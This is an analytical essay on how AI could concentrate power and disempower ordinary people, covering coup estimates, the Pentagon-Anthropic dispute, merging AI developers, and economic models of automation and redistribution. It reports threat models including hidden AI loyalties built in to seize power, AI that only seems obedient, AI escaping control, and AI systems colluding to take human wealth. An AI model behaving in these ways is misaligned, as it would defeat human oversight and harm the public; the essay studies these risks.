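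The evidence that wealth can buy political power is also mixed. AI owners failed to get the results they wanted from their spending on the 2026 midterm elections, but they spent far less than they could afford if AI took over much of the economy. Power is also still widely spread. Hadshar notes that no company earns as much as 1 percent of the world's income and no country earns more than a quarter. She lists several developments that could keep power spread out, including strong competition among AI companies and slower AI progress than she fears.

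### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, November 2026), a set of estimates by a pseudonymous writer in Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent. This estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend.

Heads of government play a part in most of this risk. The two most likely routes are that an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, or that the leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Company leaders acting without a head of government account for only about 8 percent of the risk, mainly because their own government would probably notice the company's growing power and could stop it.

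These figures combine direct guesses with the output of a simple model, whose inputs are also guesses, on narrower questions. Small changes in those inputs can change the result a lot. If a route has three steps, each with a 60 percent chance, its overall probability is about 22 percent. At 50 percent per step it is 12.5 percent, and at 70 percent it is about 34 percent.

The 23 percent figure also assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and obeys its controllers, so a plain forecast would be lower. Someone who thought there was an 80 percent chance of superintelligence this century, and a 50 percent chance that it would then obey its controllers, would put the risk from these routes at about 9 percent. Other cases could add to that risk. Forethought points out that someone might stage a coup with AI that only seemed obedient, then lose power to the AI. The estimate also excludes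 rule by a group of several hundred people, although everyone else might be just as powerless.

The ranking of the routes is therefore more useful than the percentages. It suggests that people who worry only about AI companies are neglecting the larger danger. The low figure for company leaders depends on governments being able and willing to stop them. A dispute over military AI has partly tested whether governments could and would do so.

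### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later talks, Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the military's use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it on Pentagon work.

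On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had enough reason to consider Claude's continued use in its systems a national security risk. A month earlier, a federal judge in San Francisco had ruled against the government over a separate designation under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the judge found that designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

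The government and Anthropic were both worried about dangers that Forethought describes. The law firm reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. An army should worry about a supplier that might control its systems from outside. Anthropic wanted to rule out the uses of AI that would most help a leader do without soldiers and informants.

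The case supports the view that a government can restrain an AI company, as does the order in June that led Anthropic to switch off its newest models within hours. But neither action stopped Anthropic from training stronger models, and Anthropic had made its products and its conditions public. A government would find it harder to act against a company that hid what its internal models could do.

The dispute is less reassuring about heads of government. Forethought recommends that government contracts include rules against misusing AI. But when Anthropic insisted on such limits, the Pentagon punished it, and a government can also look for a supplier that sets fewer conditions. A law imposing the limits on every supplier would make them harder to evade. The courts did provide some check, since one judge ruled against the government and another dissented in Washington.

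### Who is most exposed

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk. The survey ran for three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

The experts rated the severity of "power centralization" at 3.47 out of 5, just below the highest score of 3.49. They gave it an 18 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions against AI risks, and 11 percent if they took practical, cost-effective ones. It was among the three greatest concerns of 23.5 percent of the experts, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 percent.

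The 18 percent estimate covers more than the chance of a coup. The study's definition of power centralisation includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a catastrophe could mean more than $100 billion in financial losses, a million deaths or the collapse of democracy. The experts may also have had different outcomes in mind.

The experts' answers about who would suffer are more relevant to the motives of wealthy actors. They agreed that AI users were extremely vulnerable to power centralisation. They rated the companies that supply computing power and data as only minimally vulnerable to most risks, and Saeri and colleagues do not list power centralisation among the exceptions. AI developers fell in between. If the experts are right, the companies that own most of the chips could do the most to prevent power centralisation but have little to fear from it.

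But the people who run those companies might have more to fear than the companies do. A dictator could seize their fortunes or imprison them. Forethought and Hadshar argue that most people with power should want safeguards, since any of them could lose to a rival. Jones's model of wealth and risk supports this argument if extra consumption quickly loses its value. A very rich person could hardly live better by ruling the world, and he could lose everything trying. Someone who wants power for its own sake might still take the chance.

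Company leaders and presidents each have a self-interested reason to limit what the other can do with AI. This may protect the public while they remain rivals, but the protection would disappear if a president and a company leader decided to share power. Such an alliance is one of the two most likely routes to seizing power in nonplus's estimates.

### The case for and against fewer developers

Measures against other AI dangers can make it easier to seize power. If a government let only licensed companies train frontier models, it could keep reckless developers out and hold the rest to the same precautions. Merging the leading projects would end the race between them. But either policy would leave fewer people in control of powerful AI, and licensing would also give officials a way to punish companies that displeased them.

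Forethought gives a fictional example in which the United States merges all its frontier AI work into one project in 2030 to protect national security. The director gradually replaces the researchers with AI that answers only to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he has his AI build a hidden loyalty to himself into every later system. When the president moves towards war, the director uses the army's robots to take over. He declares himself head of state and promises a "more rational governance structure".

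Whether a merger is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces one danger, how much it increases the other and how bad each would be. The figures below are invented.

| | Several competing developers | One merged project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI escapes human control | 10% | 5% |
| Chance that a few people seize power | 5% | 15% |

Here the merger lowers the risk of losing control of AI by 5 percentage points and raises the risk of a seizure of power by 10, so it is a good idea only if losing control would be more than twice as bad. People disagree about how the two compare. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar, 2025), the post that introduced the Forethought report, describes coups as comparable in importance to a takeover by AI. Davidson has argued elsewhere that a takeover by one person might be worse. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone and a dictator to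 leave people alive would probably favour the merger.

The people who would run the merged project have different interests from everyone else, because they would lose much less from a seizure of power if they carried it out themselves. They are also the most likely to be asked whether the merger is necessary.

Forethought recommends against centralising AI development unless doing so is necessary to reduce other risks. The race model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports this advice, because even a race between two hostile teams was very dangerous in it. Common rules could slow a race without merging the companies. For example, any developer that met a published standard could receive a licence, and an independent regulator could enforce the same waiting periods on all developers. The rules would have to bind foreign developers too, or the race between countries would continue.

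### Banning superintelligence for now

Some people reject the choice between many developers and few because they think nobody should build superintelligence yet. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents the view of researchers at MIRI that anyone who builds it with something like current methods should expect human extinction. On that view, merging developers would mainly change who caused the extinction. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* calling for a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can proceed safely, and strong public support.

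An effective ban on superintelligence would be full restraint, and it would reduce both dangers in the table. No company or president could use superintelligence to seize power if nobody had it. Weaker AI could still help a government monitor its citizens, so most of Forethought's safeguards would remain necessary.

Enforcing the ban would itself require power. Governments would have to inspect large data centres, including those of rival countries, and shut down any that broke the rules. Inspectors could abuse that authority, but the ability to switch off computers is much less dangerous than command of billions of AI workers. Cheating is a bigger problem, because a government that secretly broke the ban while its rivals complied could gain the exclusive access the ban was meant to prevent.

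### How quickly institutions change

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that superintelligence will suddenly remake society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will determine how quickly it affects society. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks.

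If they are right, a company with a large technical lead could not quickly turn it into control of a country. Armies and ministries would take years to hand important work to AI, and lawmakers could use that time to introduce safeguards. Forethought would reply that a war or other emergency can rush these decisions. AI companies can also automate their own research without waiting for any outside institution, and hidden loyalties would probably begin there.

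Institutions that act slowly may also be slow to protect themselves. Sixteen months after Anthropic signed its contract with the Pentagon, the two were still in court over the terms for military use of AI. By then, Anthropic had models it was unwilling to put on general sale.

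## What happens to everyone else when labour loses its value

Most people could lose their power without a coup. If AI replaced the workers, taxpayers and soldiers whom governments and employers depend on, people's bargaining power could gradually disappear through legal business decisions. Limiting control of AI to a few careful owners would not prevent this, so premise 4 could fail even if the owners meant no harm.

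### Why elites gave poor people the vote

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that nineteenth-century elites feared revolution and couldn't prevent it with promises of money, so they gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them.

In this model, a rich minority governs a poor majority, and the poor can organise well enough to overthrow the government only in some years. In those years, the rich can try to prevent a revolution by taxing themselves and paying the poor, but they will stop paying once the danger has passed. The poor know this, so the payments may not be enough. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem because it lets them set taxes even in years when they can't revolt.

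Suppose average income is 100, a poor person earns 40, and the highest workable tax would raise the poor person's income to 64. A revolution would destroy so much that each poor person would end up with 56. The poor therefore prefer democracy to revolution, because democracy gives them 64 every year. Whether they also prefer temporary payments to revolution depends on how often they expect to threaten the rich again. In the figures below, next year's income is worth 90 percent of this year's.

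| How often the poor can threaten a revolution in future | Yearly value of temporary payments to a poor person | What the rich must do to prevent a revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Never again | 42 | Share the vote |
| Half of all years | 53 | Share the vote |
| Four years in five | 60 | Keep paying |

This could explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state in the nineteenth century but full democracy only in 1919. German workers were strong enough to make the state keep paying benefits, while British workers were less organised and needed the vote to secure them.

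British politicians said much the same at the time. The prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced electoral reform in 1831 after years of riots, telling parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Another reform followed riots in London's Hyde Park in 1866 and raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Taxes then rose from 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, though the First World War must account for some of that. The share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2011) tested the theory on European countries between 1820 and 1938 and found support for it.

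Fear of revolution doesn't explain every extension of the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think British women won the vote mostly because attitudes had changed. This exception is encouraging because it suggests people can gain political rights without being able to overthrow the government.

#### When force is cheaper

The rich in this model can't use force. In an earlier paper, *Democratization or Repression?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (1999) let the elite repress the poor, make a small concession or grant full democracy. The poor don't know how strong the government is, so a small concession may look like weakness and encourage them to revolt. The elite may then have to choose between force and full democracy, and will pick whichever leaves them better off.

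In the example above, if the rich are a fifth of the population, each of them earns 340, and democracy would cut that to 244. A rich person would prefer force to democracy if his share of the cost of force were below 96 a year. AI could make force more likely by making surveillance and soldiers cheaper. It could also make the rich richer, which would give them more to lose from democracy.

But AI would also give the poor more reason to revolt, since someone whose wages fell from 40 to 5 would have little to lose. Under this theory, automation might or might not end democracy, depending on whether governments' ability to stop revolts grows faster than people's desperation. The 2000 model also assumes that the rich can't take the vote back once they grant it. Anyone who applies the theory to today's democracies therefore has to explain how people would lose the vote, or why it would stop protecting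 them.

### Governments that don't need taxpayers

*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, offers an explanation by comparing AI with oil. A government funded by income taxes has a reason to build schools and roads, because educated people with good transport earn more and pay more tax. A government funded by oil doesn't have that reason. Many countries rich in natural resources have very poor populations, a pattern economists call the resource curse.

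Drago and Laine expect governments and companies to neglect people in the same way once most of their income comes from AI. They think the effect would be stronger than with oil. Oil eventually runs out, so oil states have some reason to develop other industries, and they still need people to run their ministries and armies. AI would keep improving and could do those jobs too.

Their argument suggests watching how much of their revenue governments get from AI companies. In 2022, company taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Saudi Arabia's government gets about 75 percent of its revenue from oil. If rich democracies came to rely that heavily on a few AI companies, their governments would have much less financial reason to invest in people.

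Oil money hasn't affected every country in the same way, though. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both very poor autocracies in the 1970s, and both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. By 2010, child mortality was 9 per 1,000 births in Oman and 109 per 1,000 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, found that Gulf rulers built welfare states when they faced a credible threat of revolt, which fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. Norway had a stable democracy before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

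Drago and Laine doubt that threats of revolt would work against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones. They therefore think a country probably needs to be a working democracy before automation arrives.

A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected on LessWrong that countries such as Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways to show what good institutions can do. The reader also thought the scenario required AI to stop improving just when it could do every job but was not yet dangerous. The second objection is more serious, because governments' incentives would hardly matter if AI went on to escape human control. But the curse could still do a lot of harm before then.

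Pensioners are another problem for the theory. They do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Drago and Laine could reply that working people pay for pensions and expect to receive them later. Even so, the example suggests that voters can protect people who bring in little revenue, so the theory is more convincing for autocracies than for established democracies.

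### How the losses could reinforce one another

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from governments to the economy and culture. It says that people influence society both deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and just by taking part. American consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the economy, and workers receive about 60 percent of national income. Companies have to care what people want because people are their customers and staff.

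Losing influence in one area could make it harder for people to resist losing it elsewhere, even if nobody wants them to lose power. For example, a delivery company might replace its managers with AI because its competitors had done so. It could spend some of the savings on lobbying for lower taxes and looser rules. The government would have reason to listen, because it would be collecting less tax from workers and more from such companies. Voters could object, but many of them would get their news and advice from AI systems that companies had built.

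Kulveit and colleagues also make a less familiar argument about culture, comparing ideas to organisms that need human hosts. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers would eventually run out of them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology after it stopped benefiting anyone. Their early, mostly harmless example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Conversations with Sydney spread online and entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can make some models from other companies behave like it.

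At best, people would become comfortable but unimportant, living on shares or welfare while AI systems made most decisions. At worst, AI businesses would outbid them for land and energy until they couldn't afford food. Kulveit and colleagues think that this could end in extinction and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it. Making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough, because a lobbying system that faithfully served the delivery company would still help to weaken everyone else.

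This scenario requires AI to become better and cheaper than people at nearly everything. Competition must put anyone who keeps people in charge at a disadvantage, and people must fail to organise in time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment could interrupt that progress by depriving companies of customers or by provoking riots and new laws. American voters were already rejecting data centres in November 2026, when most of them had lost little or nothing to AI. But a country that slowed down might fall behind a rival that didn't, so the interruption might not last.

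It also doesn't follow that people lose all influence once nobody needs their work. A landlord who never works still has money, and companies still compete for it. If everyone owned part of the AI economy, companies would have to keep serving people. People's influence would therefore depend largely on who owned that economy.

### Who would own the machines

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy in which AI takes over all human work on a single date that nobody knows in advance. From then on, the wages people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI that replaced them. How much of this AI labour a household controls depends on its wealth on that date:

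household's AI labour = (k/K)^λ ÷ the average of (k/K)^λ across all households

Here *k* is the household's wealth, *K* is average wealth, and the result is the household's AI labour as a multiple of the average household's. λ measures how strongly a household's AI labour depends on its wealth. If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount. If λ is 1, a household that is 10 percent richer gets 10 percent more. Suppose there are ten households, and one is ten times as rich as each of the others.

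| λ | Rich household's share of all AI labour | Share of each other household |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 53% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 92% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0.01% |

People who expected this would start saving now. Maresca took the likely dates of the AI's arrival from published forecasts and assumed that it would raise productivity growth from 1.8 to 30 percent a year. With λ at 1, one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent before the AI exists, compared with about 3 percent when wealth gives no advantage. Lenders demand these rates because they can't invest the money they lend in a bigger claim on future AI labour.

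The extra saving is largely futile. Each household saves to get ahead, but the others do the same, so they all consume less and nobody gains a relative advantage. The race between AI developers is similar, except that they compete on speed rather than savings.

Maresca assumes the allocation rule instead of deriving it, and leaves open whether the rich would get their larger share through markets or politics. He also assumes that the total amount of AI labour is fixed, so one household can gain only at another's expense, though in reality companies could build more. American one-year rates stayed well below 10 percent in the first years of the AI boom, which suggests that most savers didn't expect anything like this soon. Maresca notes that the forecasters probably hold very different views from the average household.

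#### When machines can build more machines

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel, argues that investment by the rich used to partly correct the inequality it caused. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich bought more equipment, each extra piece earned less and workers became more valuable. If the economy could keep adding robots that need no workers, the essay argues, the robots would stay useful as they multiplied, and nearly all income would eventually go to their owners.

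The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In America it is 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits, 0.75 for wealth, and apparently above 0.9 for ownership of public shares. Trammell and Patel suggest that after full automation the Gini coefficient for income could settle at around 0.95, even if everyone saved and invested equally well. The highest ever recorded for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

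The rich also tend to save more and earn better returns, so the gap would probably keep growing. If one family's fortune grows by 10 percent a year and another's by 8 percent, the ratio between the two fortunes becomes 2.5 times as large in 50 years. Owning a home wouldn't help much, because an ordinary house contributes nothing to an automated economy. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

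Poor countries would be especially exposed. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, because new equipment made their underused workers much more productive. If robots could do the work anywhere, that advantage would disappear. Selling natural resources could make up for only a little of the loss, since resources account for about 5 percent of the world's income and foreigners own many of those in poor countries.

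Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a worldwide capital tax that rises with wealth. A tax in only one country would drive investment elsewhere, and faster growth would speed this up. An investor earning 5 percent a year would take about a decade to have twice as much in the low-tax country just by moving new investment there, while one earning 100 percent would take a year.

#### Replies to Trammell and Patel

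Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that workers' share of income could fall far without reaching zero. For it to reach zero, machines would have to replace people perfectly in every task, or investment would have to stay profitable no matter how many machines already existed. The second condition is hard to meet because AI hardware goes out of date quickly. If hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want a 3 percent return, new machines must keep earning 33 percent a year indefinitely.

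Albrecht also thinks a capital tax would hurt the people it was meant to help. Savers who earned less after tax would invest less, leaving workers with fewer machines and lower wages. A worldwide tax wouldn't solve this, because savers could still spend their money instead of investing it.

The disagreement is partly about timing. While workers still earn most of their income from wages, Albrecht's warning matters. Once wages have nearly vanished, a tax can't reduce them much further, and income from capital becomes the obvious thing to tax. Albrecht accepts that capital's share could reach 70 or 80 percent, which would already remove much of the bargaining power that Acemoglu and Robinson's theory relies on.

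Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even if labour became worthless. They argue that people have power if they are necessary for production, but also if they can destroy things. AI could spread this destructive power widely, and society might find a way to give everyone enough of it to demand a say, but not enough to devastate the world.

The leverage that Trammell and Patel hope people will have depends on being able to use AI as a weapon. That is an uncomfortable foundation for democracy, and restrictions on the strongest models will take the leverage away if they stop people from using AI this way.

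### What has happened to jobs so far

These theories describe an economy that doesn't exist yet. Studies published in 2026 found modest and mixed effects on employment, mostly among young people.

The Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. This comparison can't easily prove that AI caused the gap, since higher interest rates or a slump in technology hiring could affect the same jobs.

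The Banque de France described a similar pattern in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026). Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Companies may be using AI to avoid hiring beginners while keeping the staff they have. If so, total headcount could take years to show the damage, as older workers retire and nobody replaces them.

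Call centres are among the businesses that chatbots could most easily replace. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that call centre employment worldwide was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. The firm says the decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, but that timing doesn't prove that chatbots caused it.

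None of this comes close to the collapse in wages that the theories assume. Governments still depend on workers for taxes, and companies still depend on them as staff and customers.

### Would the rich be safe?

Rich people who lose their income from work could live on what they own, but Borretti argues in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* that this protection would be temporary. He imagines an economy in which AI does all the work and the state enforces property rights. Shareholders do neither, so nobody would need them.

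Borretti expects the government to break with the shareholders during a war, when it wants their factories and they go to court to keep them. Governments today have a practical reason to respect property, because people work and invest less if they expect the state to take the results. AI systems would carry on working whoever owned them, so the government could arrest the owners and seize their shares without losing any production.

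Ministers and generals would lose their power next. A human commander needs sleep and understands only a fraction of what an AI knows. A country that waited for its leaders to decide might lose to one that let AI respond at once. Borretti thinks governments would hand over more and more decisions to AI until the people in charge had only ceremonial roles.

He says the main disagreement is over how much political power the rich have, and he thinks they have little. Some events of 2026 support him. AI owners spent heavily on the midterm elections with poor results, and the Pentagon punished Anthropic for insisting on conditions. But a company leader who allied with a president would be part of the government that did the seizing. Retired investors with no such connections would have more to fear.

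Governments have also let rich families who contribute nothing keep their estates for generations, partly because seizing one family's property would frighten others whose support the rulers need. Borretti's argument is strong only when rulers no longer need anyone's support.

#### AI systems and property rights

In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz asks why superintelligent AI would respect human property at all. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared relying on legal ownership of such an AI to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. If AI systems escaped human control, owning shares would not protect people.

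People could also lose their wealth without theft. AI systems may need property rights to trade, and some people want to grant them these rights to give them a stake in the legal system. Mowshowitz expects that AI systems would then eventually own nearly all the capital, because they would invest better than people. If they started with 1 percent of all wealth, and their wealth grew by 30 percent a year while people's grew by 10 percent, they would own more than half of it within 28 years. They might then agree among themselves to take the rest while respecting one another's property.

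If Borretti or Mowshowitz is right, full automation would harm everyone, including the rich, but for the first few years it would look like a harm the rich could avoid. AI owners and other wealthy people would then have a selfish reason to support restraint now. But people who believe their shares will protect them won't see that reason, just as the owner of a shelter may underestimate a danger that the shelter can't keep out. They may no longer have the power to stop automation by the time they discover their mistake.

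### Who would compensate the losers

A society with fully automated production could afford to look after everyone. Mowshowitz thinks a very small tax would keep everybody alive and comfortable, because the economy would be so large. The harder questions are what the government should tax and whether it would keep paying.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), a survey from September, compares proposals including a universal basic income and taxes on robots, land, energy and the text that AI models process. It considers how each would affect inequality when AI is only a tool, when it can do some essential tasks alone, and when it can do all of them. In the last case, Growiec et al. expect software to become plentiful while computers and robots remain scarce. Nearly all income would go to the owners of that equipment, so only policies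 that share its ownership or earnings would reduce inequality for long.

Taxes on wages would fail because they shrink with workers' share of national income. If workers receive 60 percent of national income and pay a quarter of it in tax, the government collects 15 percent of national income. If their share falls to 10 percent, the same tax rate collects 2.5 percent. To make up the difference, the government would have to take about another 14 percent of all non-wage income.

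Growiec and colleagues favour a basic income paid for by taxes on capital, or "universal basic capital", which would give everyone a share of the equipment itself. Both are difficult for a country whose AI belongs to foreigners. Growiec and colleagues note that profits that go abroad help its citizens no more than profits kept by an independent AI. Since most new AI computing power has gone to the United States, many governments would depend on American generosity to fund either policy.

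#### Promises made before automation

An older proposal relied on companies instead of governments. Under the Windfall Clause, which researchers at the University of Oxford put forward in 2019, AI companies would sign an advance commitment to give away part of any profits large enough to make up a substantial share of the world economy. Signing early would be cheap, because no company could count on ever earning that much.

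A promise to share profits with the public becomes expensive to keep just as it begins to matter. OpenAI once capped its investors' profits so that any excess could benefit the public. As Drago and Laine point out, by 2025 the company was changing its structure to remove the cap, long before it had automated the economy.

Government promises, such as Chen's transfers, have the same weakness. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a promise of payments is least credible when the poor can never threaten the rich again, because the rich then have no reason to keep it. Automation could permanently remove the poor's ability to threaten the rich.

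Some promises to redistribute income are harder for governments to break than others. Acemoglu and Robinson observe that most countries find social security harder to cut than other kinds of redistribution, and that constitutions can restrict what later governments do. Giving people shares in AI companies before automation might work better than promising them an income afterwards, because a government would have to take the shares away rather than just fail to pay. The shares would be safer still if they let people vote on how the companies used their AI. But shareholders would depend on courts to enforce their rights, and poor people might sell their shares early to pay the rent.

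Trammell and Patel would tax capital itself, not just the income from it, partly because that spreads power as well as money. Albrecht's objection is strongest if the tax comes early, when it could still lower wages. Waiting would avoid that, but workers would then have to ask for a share of the capital after losing the ability to strike.
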